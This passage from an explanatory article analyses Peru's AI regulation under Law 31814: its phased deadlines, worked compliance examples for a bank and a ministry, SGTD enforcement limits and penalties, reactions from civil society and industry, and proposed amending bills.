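The prohibitions in article 23 fall outside the phasing. They have applied to everyone since January 2026, including a village shop or a type G municipality that will never have to write an AI policy. The same goes for the principles, the data protection rules in article 26 and the ethical duties in article 27. Public bodies have also had to use Peru's technical standards on information security and risk management since January, because that duty comes from a final provision outside the phased chapters.

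The deadlines for smaller firms do not vary by sector, so a small firm can have to comply before a large one in the same business. A large hotel chain that uses AI to set room prices probably belongs to "all other uses" and has until 2029, while a small hotel with the same software has until 2027. The drafters presumably wanted to give small firms more time, and the schedule does so in health and finance, but it does not let a small firm choose the later date for its sector.

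Companies in the same supply chain can also have different start dates. If a large insurer buys a model from a small software firm, the insurer's duties began in September 2026 and the supplier's begin a year later. The insurer therefore needs details of the model's data sources and logic for its register before the decree obliges the supplier to record them. The obvious remedy is again a contract, which can require the supplier to provide those details.

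### Example: a bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a large private bank buys a model that estimates, from people's income, debts and payment history, how likely they are to repay a loan. As the implementer, the bank would go through these steps:

1. It classifies the use, which is on the high-risk list.
2. It checks the date. Finance belongs to the first group, and the bank is too large for the small-firm timetable. Ramirez Huancayo (2026), in *Habrá más control a créditos bancarios que se otorguen con IA*, gives 10 September 2026 as the date on which the sector's adaptation period ended.
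3. It adopts its policies and trains its staff on the risks of AI.
4. It decides whether to do an impact assessment. Suppose it does one and finds that the model marks down people who are paid in cash, even when they have always repaid their debts. The bank then has to correct this before launch and keep the file for three years. If it decides against an assessment, it has not broken article 32.
5. It opens a register for the model, with its data sources, logic and expected impacts.
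6. It tells applicants in the loan app, before they apply, that a model will estimate their ability to repay and can lead to a refusal or a lower limit. It may add a label.
7. It appoints trained credit officers who can overrule the score or switch the model off.
8. It prepares explanations for people it turns down. Nobody has a human right to a loan, so the bank might doubt that article 25.3 applies. But a refusal can involve discrimination, which is a matter of fundamental rights, and the bank cannot easily tell in advance which refusals do. Explaining all of them is safer. "Your monthly debt payments exceed half your income" would name a key factor without revealing the formula.

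A state-owned bank with the same model would have until September 2027 to comply. It would then have to do the impact assessment, and to audit the model before launch and while it runs.

### Example: a ministry that ranks households

Suppose a ministry wants to build a model that ranks poor households for a cash benefit. Its deadline was also 10 September 2026, because setting priorities for social programmes is a high-risk use and ministries belong to the executive.

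The ministry's work starts earlier than the bank's. It needs an institutional AI policy, evidence that the current ranking fails some households, and a team that might include a statistician, a lawyer and someone with field experience of the programme. It puts the project in its digital government plan and develops the model under ISO/IEC 42001.

The ministry must then carry out an impact assessment. This might show that the model uses electricity consumption as a sign of income. In villages where several families share a meter, each would look richer than it is and drop down the ranking. The ministry would have to correct this before launch, perhaps by dividing consumption by the number of families on the meter, and document the change. It must also remove personal data the model doesn't need and run the first security audit.

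The ministry publishes the source code. Applicants could use it to learn which answers raise their position and adjust their answers. Article 28.8 contains no exception to the publication duty for that risk.

Before collecting a household's data, the ministry explains on the form or in person that a model will help rank households by priority. Most of these people will never use the software themselves, but they still count as passive users. Trained officials must be able to change a household's position in the ranking. If a family misses out, the case for an explanation is stronger than at the bank, because the family may need the benefit to buy enough food. The ministry should be able to tell them which facts affected the decision, such as recorded income or number of children, so they can point out mistakes. Audits continue for as long as the model is in use.

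The decree doesn't state whether the ministry must retrospectively assess a model that was already in use before the deadline. Article 30 requires an assessment "prior to" development or deployment, and such a model has already passed both stages. The duty to audit during operation clearly covers it, and a major new version would probably count as new development.

### A bank's hiring tool

The same private bank might use AI to rank job applicants. That is high-risk too, but the deadline is uncertain. The timetable covers "uses of AI in the sectors" it names, with finance in 2026 and labour in 2027, and a bank's hiring tool could fall under either.

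The later date seems slightly more convincing. Hardly any company belongs to a "labour" industry, apart from recruitment agencies, so the word makes most sense as a description of what a system is used for. On that reading, a hiring tool belongs to labour whatever the employer's industry. The sectors also resemble the portfolios of Peru's ministries, and *Tablero digital 2026*, a column on digital policy (Montezuma, 2026), likewise counts "economy and finance" as a single sector. However, going by the company's industry would be simpler, because a bank would have one date for all its systems.

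If the tool counts as finance, the bank has had to inform applicants, keep a register and provide trained human oversight since September 2026. If it counts as labour, the first two duties start a year later, and the oversight duty may never apply, since article 31.4 mentions finance but not labour. The SGTD could settle which category applies with a binding opinion under article 8. Until it does, a cautious bank would treat the tool like its credit model and follow the earlier date.

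## Who enforces the regulation, and how has it been received and applied?

The SGTD supervises compliance but cannot fine anyone. Under articles 8 and 34 to 36 of the decree, as published in El Peruano, it can interpret the rules, ask questions and send warnings. It must refer suspected breaches to authorities that can impose penalties under their own powers. A breach can therefore be punished only if some other law covers the same conduct.

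### What the SGTD can do

Besides letting the SGTD issue binding opinions, article 8 makes it responsible for monitoring prohibited uses across the country.

The SGTD unit that runs the National Digital Security Centre does the day-to-day monitoring. Under article 35 it can request information about how prohibited and high-risk systems work and whether their developers and implementers comply. It can also send recommendations or technical alerts. The article calls this approach preventive. It sets no deadline for replies and no consequence for companies that ignore requests.

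Anyone can report a prohibited use or a breach of duty through the PCM's web page on AI, and parents or guardians can do so for children. The SGTD must write a protocol for these alerts and forward any that indicate harm to fundamental rights. People who believe an AI system has harmed them can also go straight to Indecopi, the ANPDP, the cybercrime investigation division or another competent body.

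Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of a model's output, and she suspects that the model gives lower scores to everyone from her district. She could alert the SGTD, which could ask the bank for its register and check which data the model uses. If the SGTD saw signs of discrimination, it would refer the case to Indecopi, which can fine companies for discriminating against consumers. Going directly to Indecopi would probably be quicker, because the SGTD cannot decide her case. But if the bank had only failed to keep a register, the SGTD would have no obvious place to refer the case, since no other law clearly requires a register.

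When officials in public bodies fail to implement the Regulation, the SGTD reports them to the Contraloría. Under Article 11, the SGTD also helps other public bodies design and train AI systems, so it may have to supervise systems that it helped build.

The SGTD receives no additional treasury funds, so it has to pay for monitoring, issuing guidelines and handling complaints out of the PCM's existing budget. It must report to Congress's science committee each March, but only on progress with AI services, the national digital policy and the AI strategy. Article 8 does not require it to count complaints, alerts or referrals.

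### Which penalties apply

Article 26 refers to one specific penalty regime, that of Law 29733 on personal data. Other penalties come from existing laws that the Regulation does not change.

| Conduct | Authority | Law that carries the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful use of personal data, including faces and voices | ANPDP | Law 29733, with fines of up to 100 tax units (S/550,000 at the 2026 value) |
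| Misleading consumers or discriminating against them | Indecopi | Consumer code, Law 29571, with fines of up to 450 tax units (S/2.475 million) |
| Infringing copyright, for example in training data | Indecopi | Copyright law, Legislative Decree 822 |
| Officials' failure to implement the Regulation | Contraloría | Law 27785 on the national control system, where the conduct matches an offence |
| Fraud and other crimes committed with AI | Police, prosecutors and courts | Penal Code and Law 30096 on computer crime |
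| A company's failure to keep an AI register, train overseers or adopt AI policies | None clearly | None, unless the failure also breaks another law |

The decree does not provide for fines or for the suspension of a company's AI operations. Aynosa (2026) warned companies of both in *IA y regulación en Perú*, published in the business daily Gestión, and said operations would be halted immediately if there was a risk of irreversible harm. A company that runs a prohibited system is breaking the law and has to stop, but nothing in the decree lets the SGTD order it to stop or fine it for continuing. The ANPDP and Indecopi can impose fines and corrective measures under their own laws, so Aynosa is partly right about the risk to companies but wrong to attribute it to the decree.

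Osterling's *Alerta Legal* (2025) describes shared supervision by the PCM, the ANPDP, Indecopi and the telecoms regulator Osiptel. This is a fair summary of who might get involved, although articles 34 to 36 do not name Osiptel. "Shared" may overstate their role, because these agencies enforce their own laws and did not gain the power to enforce the Regulation's duties.

The PCM could hardly have written fines into the decree, because Peru's general law on administrative procedure allows only a law, or a rule of equal rank, to give an authority the power to punish. The Observatorio Legislativo CELE's *Informe legislativo 18* makes a related objection to the bans: vague prohibitions are hard to reconcile with the principle of legality, because people cannot tell in advance what is forbidden. The objection is fairly minor while the bans carry no fines. If Congress added penalties and left article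 23 as it is, companies would have a good argument for challenging the penalties.

### Hiperderecho on the state's data

In Hiperderecho's main response to the final text, written the month the regulation was published, León Pacheco argues that the rules assume a state able to build and run AI systems, which takes reliable data that Peru's public bodies mostly don't have. She hardly disputes the duties themselves.

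Her best evidence comes from the government. The draft national data governance strategy rates the state's handling of data at an average of 1.88 across eight dimensions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores for data quality are low throughout because public bodies lack formal programmes, common standards and audits. By July 2025, 96 of 378 public bodies had not opened an account on the national open data platform, where the law requires them to publish. The PCM, which runs the policy, had no datasets there.

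The progress figures for 2024 are mixed. The government aimed to automate updates for 7% of the platform's datasets and reached 22%, but only 12% of public bodies published automatically, against a target of 30%. The government had no measurements for several other targets.

She cites the 2025 survey of the state's digital assets, which found that only 11% of ministries had a data governance officer, the official responsible under Article 9 of the Regulation for preventing bias in the data used to train and run AI systems.

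Her text and table contradict each other on two other survey figures. In the text, 37% of ministries did not publish datasets and 79% did not use open data. The table gives the same percentages for ministries that did. For autonomous bodies, such as the Constitutional Tribunal, the table gives 60% and 90%, and she describes these results as even worse than the ministries'. That only makes sense if the percentages count bodies that did not publish or use data, so the table's labels are probably wrong, though her argument holds under either reading.

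Her complaint about file formats is less convincing. She says most files on the platform are spreadsheets or CSV files and few are in formats that machines can really process, but programs read CSV files easily. The missing descriptions and inconsistent categories she also reports are a much bigger obstacle.

Low-quality data affects compliance as well as innovation. A ministry that ranks poor households using outdated records can write an AI policy, train its staff and finish its impact assessment on time, and still rank many families wrongly.

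### Companies and their advisers

Most of the industry figures who have commented in the press are advisers and suppliers, who stand to gain when companies take the rules seriously. The most prominent is Óscar Montezuma, whom Andina's *Ley de inteligencia artificial en Perú* (2026) identifies as chief executive of the consultancy Niubox. Two days before the September 2026 deadline, he called the operational requirements for high-risk uses non-negotiable. Niubox's head of public and regulatory affairs in Peru, Bruno Fernández de Córdoba, attended the April 2025 hearing of Congress's science committee.

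According to Correo's *Empresas peruanas* (2026), the business chamber Cámara Peruana de Inteligencia Artificial and the technology company PBS Group Perú similarly called in October 2026 for firms to move from informal use of AI to models with rules, human supervision and traceability. The Regulation already requires something close to this for high-risk uses. Their appeal suggests that informal use was still common a month after the first deadline, though PBS, as a supplier, has an interest in presenting the problem that way.

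None of these speakers publicly opposes the Regulation, but that is weak evidence of the views of banks, clinics or retailers, which have to bear the costs and have said much less about it.

### Should the duties carry penalties?

One argument for a light regime is that Congress passed the law to promote AI. *Opinión sobre el Proyecto de Ley N° 13553/2025-CR* (Peñares Flores, 2026) reproduces an opinion in which the SGTD defended the present arrangement as flexible, writing that current rules let it adapt its leadership as the technology changes. Existing laws also punish many of the worst outcomes already, such as discrimination against consumers or the misuse of personal data. Additional fines could punish the same conduct twice and deter small firms from using helpful tools.

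Supporters of binding sanctions answer that those laws mostly apply after the harm, and only if someone discovers it. For example, a rejected applicant who never learns that a model was involved will not complain to Indecopi. In the February 2026 bill *Proyecto de ley que complementa y fortalece el marco de gobernanza*, Jiménez Heredia argues that without enforceable duties on oversight and transparency, neither authorities nor users can check how a system works.

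The regulation's effect depends largely on whether organisations comply with duties that carry no real penalty. Peru's open data rules, which were also binding, offer some evidence, since about a quarter of public bodies had not taken the first step of opening an account. But many of those bodies may have lacked staff rather than willingness, and fining a small agency would not give it the staff to comply. The threat of a fine would probably have more effect on a bank, which already has the staff.

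The argument for penalties is strongest for the duties in the last row of the table, which no other law backs up. Penalties could start with a warning, followed by an order to fix the problem, with a fine only for those who ignore the order. That would address most of the worry about small firms, but creating the penalties would still require a law. Montezuma reported that in September 2026 the executive asked Congress for powers to legislate on cybersecurity, digital governance, open finance and financial inclusion. Legislative decrees issued under those powers would rank as laws and could in principle create such penalties, although his list does not mention AI by name.

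### What had happened by December 2026

The PCM approved the national AI strategy through Ministerial Resolution 152-2026-PCM, which the official gazette published on 1 May 2026, four months before the September deadline. The strategy runs to 2030 and applies to all public bodies, while companies, universities and citizens may use it as a reference, according to the state news agency Andina. It guides state policy but adds no enforcement powers. It is unclear whether the PCM also approved the data governance strategy, which was due by the same date.

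The ethical guidelines also had a firm deadline of 180 working days from the decree's publication, which fell around the beginning of June 2026. There is no evidence that the SGTD met it. Nor does the SGTD appear to have issued the transparency guidelines or the rules on impact assessments, which have no deadline. It issues such texts through secretarial resolutions, which attract less attention than ministerial ones, so it may have approved something without many people noticing. If it hasn't, public bodies have had to assess high-risk systems since September without the rules meant to explain how.

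The decree created the web page for alerts and complaints. There is no evidence of a published protocol for handling them, or of figures on how many people have used the page.

The first group of public bodies and companies reached its deadline on 10 September 2026. Press accounts differed on what that meant. In a video recorded a week earlier, Andina said that five sectors had to start adapting on that day, whereas Ramirez Huancayo wrote afterwards that the adaptation period had ended. The decree supports Ramirez Huancayo's account, so a clinic that relied on Andina's might have started preparing too late.

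Some public bodies prepared in time. SUNAT adopted its AI policy in July, and the pensions office also has one. Two policies are little evidence of how well the rest of the executive, Congress and the courts prepared, and adopting a policy is one of the easier duties to fulfil. There is no public record of the SGTD referring a case to another authority under the Regulation, or of any authority penalising an organisation for missing the deadline. Three months is a short time for an investigation, so the lack of a record does not yet prove that nobody is enforcing the rules.

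### The dispute over Indecopi's own use of AI

Indecopi is one of the authorities that receive complaints about AI. Its own inspection plan for 2026 includes more than 1,700 actions and relies partly on AI tools to strengthen inspections and digital monitoring, especially of online shops, according to Osterling's *Boletin Defensa del Consumidor Febrero 2026* (2026).

In July a PCM report reopened a debate over whether the agency may use such tools in proceedings that can end in a fine. Rosales Diaz (2026), in *Uso de IA en procesos sancionadores*, reported that specialists disagreed on whether the current legal framework allows this use. The disagreement concerns the principle of legality and the guarantees of due process.

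The argument against Indecopi using AI in sanction proceedings is that a public body may do only what the law authorises, and that this matters most when it imposes penalties. Neither Law 31814 nor the Regulation expressly permits this use. A company also needs to know how the agency obtained its evidence in order to challenge it. If a program flagged 400 online shops for misleading prices, each shop would want to know what the program looked for and how often it was wrong.

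In its favour, Indecopi already has the legal power to inspect and punish, and software is only a means of using that power. The Regulation expects public bodies to use AI and sets conditions for it, which would be odd if each use needed a separate law. Article 23 does not prohibit AI in sanction proceedings, and article 24 does not list this use as high-risk.

The answer probably depends on the task. A program that searches websites for suspicious offers for an inspector to check is hard to distinguish from an ordinary search tool. One that sets the fine or decides whether a company is guilty is much harder to defend, and might be high-risk under the residual clause if officials could not easily supervise it.

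The Regulation gives the accused company little help in either case. The right to an explanation belongs to users, who are natural persons, so a company cannot easily claim it. The company would have to rely on the general duty of public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. The SGTD could issue a binding opinion to clarify how the Regulation applies, but the opinion could not give Indecopi a legal power it lacks.

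### Bills to amend Law 31814

Members of Congress introduced at least three bills after the Regulation was published. Bill 13553/2025-CR, by Jhakeline Katy Ugarte Mamani, would change very little. Article 4 of the law requires the national authority to promote a collaborative AI ecosystem, and the bill would change the wording to a "progressive, rights-protecting and collaborative" ecosystem. The executive would then have 60 days to amend the Regulation accordingly.

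Peñares Flores records that the SGTD called the bill not viable. It objected that the new words create no duty, power or legal consequence, and that repeating ideas already in the law could cause uncertainty. Concytec, the national science council, found that the law's principles already cover the protection of rights. The objections are sound, because nobody could say what the executive would have to change in the Regulation within those 60 days. In a later document on the same bill, the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros referred back to its earlier opinion. The Justice Ministry also produced a legal report, *Informe Legal N.° 082-2026-JUS/DGDNCR* (Borda Gonzales, 2026).

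The other two bills would make real changes. Medina Hermosilla's November 2025 proposal, *Ley que modifica la Ley N° 31814*, concentrates on private companies. She argues that the Regulation leaves a gap in their obligations. This overstates the problem, since articles 31 to 33 deal only with those obligations, but she is right that article 3 poorly describes how the Regulation covers the private sector and does not mention foreign suppliers. Jiménez Heredia's bill goes further and also covers the public sector.

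| Subject | The Regulation | Medina Hermosilla | Jiménez Heredia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign firms | No express rule | Covered if they offer products or services in Peru | Covered if their systems have effects in Peru |
| Register of high-risk systems | Each company keeps its own | National register, compulsory before a system enters the market | National register, public except for trade secrets, national security and personal data |
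| Impact assessment | Compulsory for public bodies, voluntary for companies | No change | Compulsory for everyone, and again after substantial changes |
| Audits | Security audits for public bodies | No change | Internal and external audits of all high-risk systems |
| Human review of a decision | Oversight by trained staff, but no individual right to a review | A general right to due process | A right to review by a competent person |
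| Liability for harm | Left to other laws | Organisations answer for harm to consumers | Developers, providers and operators answer for harm if they neglect listed duties |
| Defence and national security | Exempt if five principles are met | Exempt without conditions | No general exemption |
| Penalties | None of its own | None | Those of existing sector regimes |

The defence and security exemption in Medina Hermosilla's bill would weaken the protection of rights, perhaps by accident. The bill copies most of article 3 of the Regulation but leaves out the principles that article 4 attaches to the exemption.

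The penalties clause in Jiménez Heredia's bill makes every breach of the law and the Regulation punishable "under the applicable sectoral administrative regimes", but it doesn't define offences or set amounts, so the ANPDP could still object that its law does not list a missing AI register as an offence. The bill would at least give the duties the rank of law, which would resolve much of the doubt about their legal basis. Like the decree, it provides no new funding, although someone would have to run the register and organise the audits.

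The SGTD's objections to bill 13553 would not apply to these two, because both create duties with legal effects. The government's view of them is unclear. None of the three bills appears to have become law by December 2026. The Congress that received them ended its term in July, and bills from an outgoing Congress normally go to the archive unless the new one agrees to revive them.
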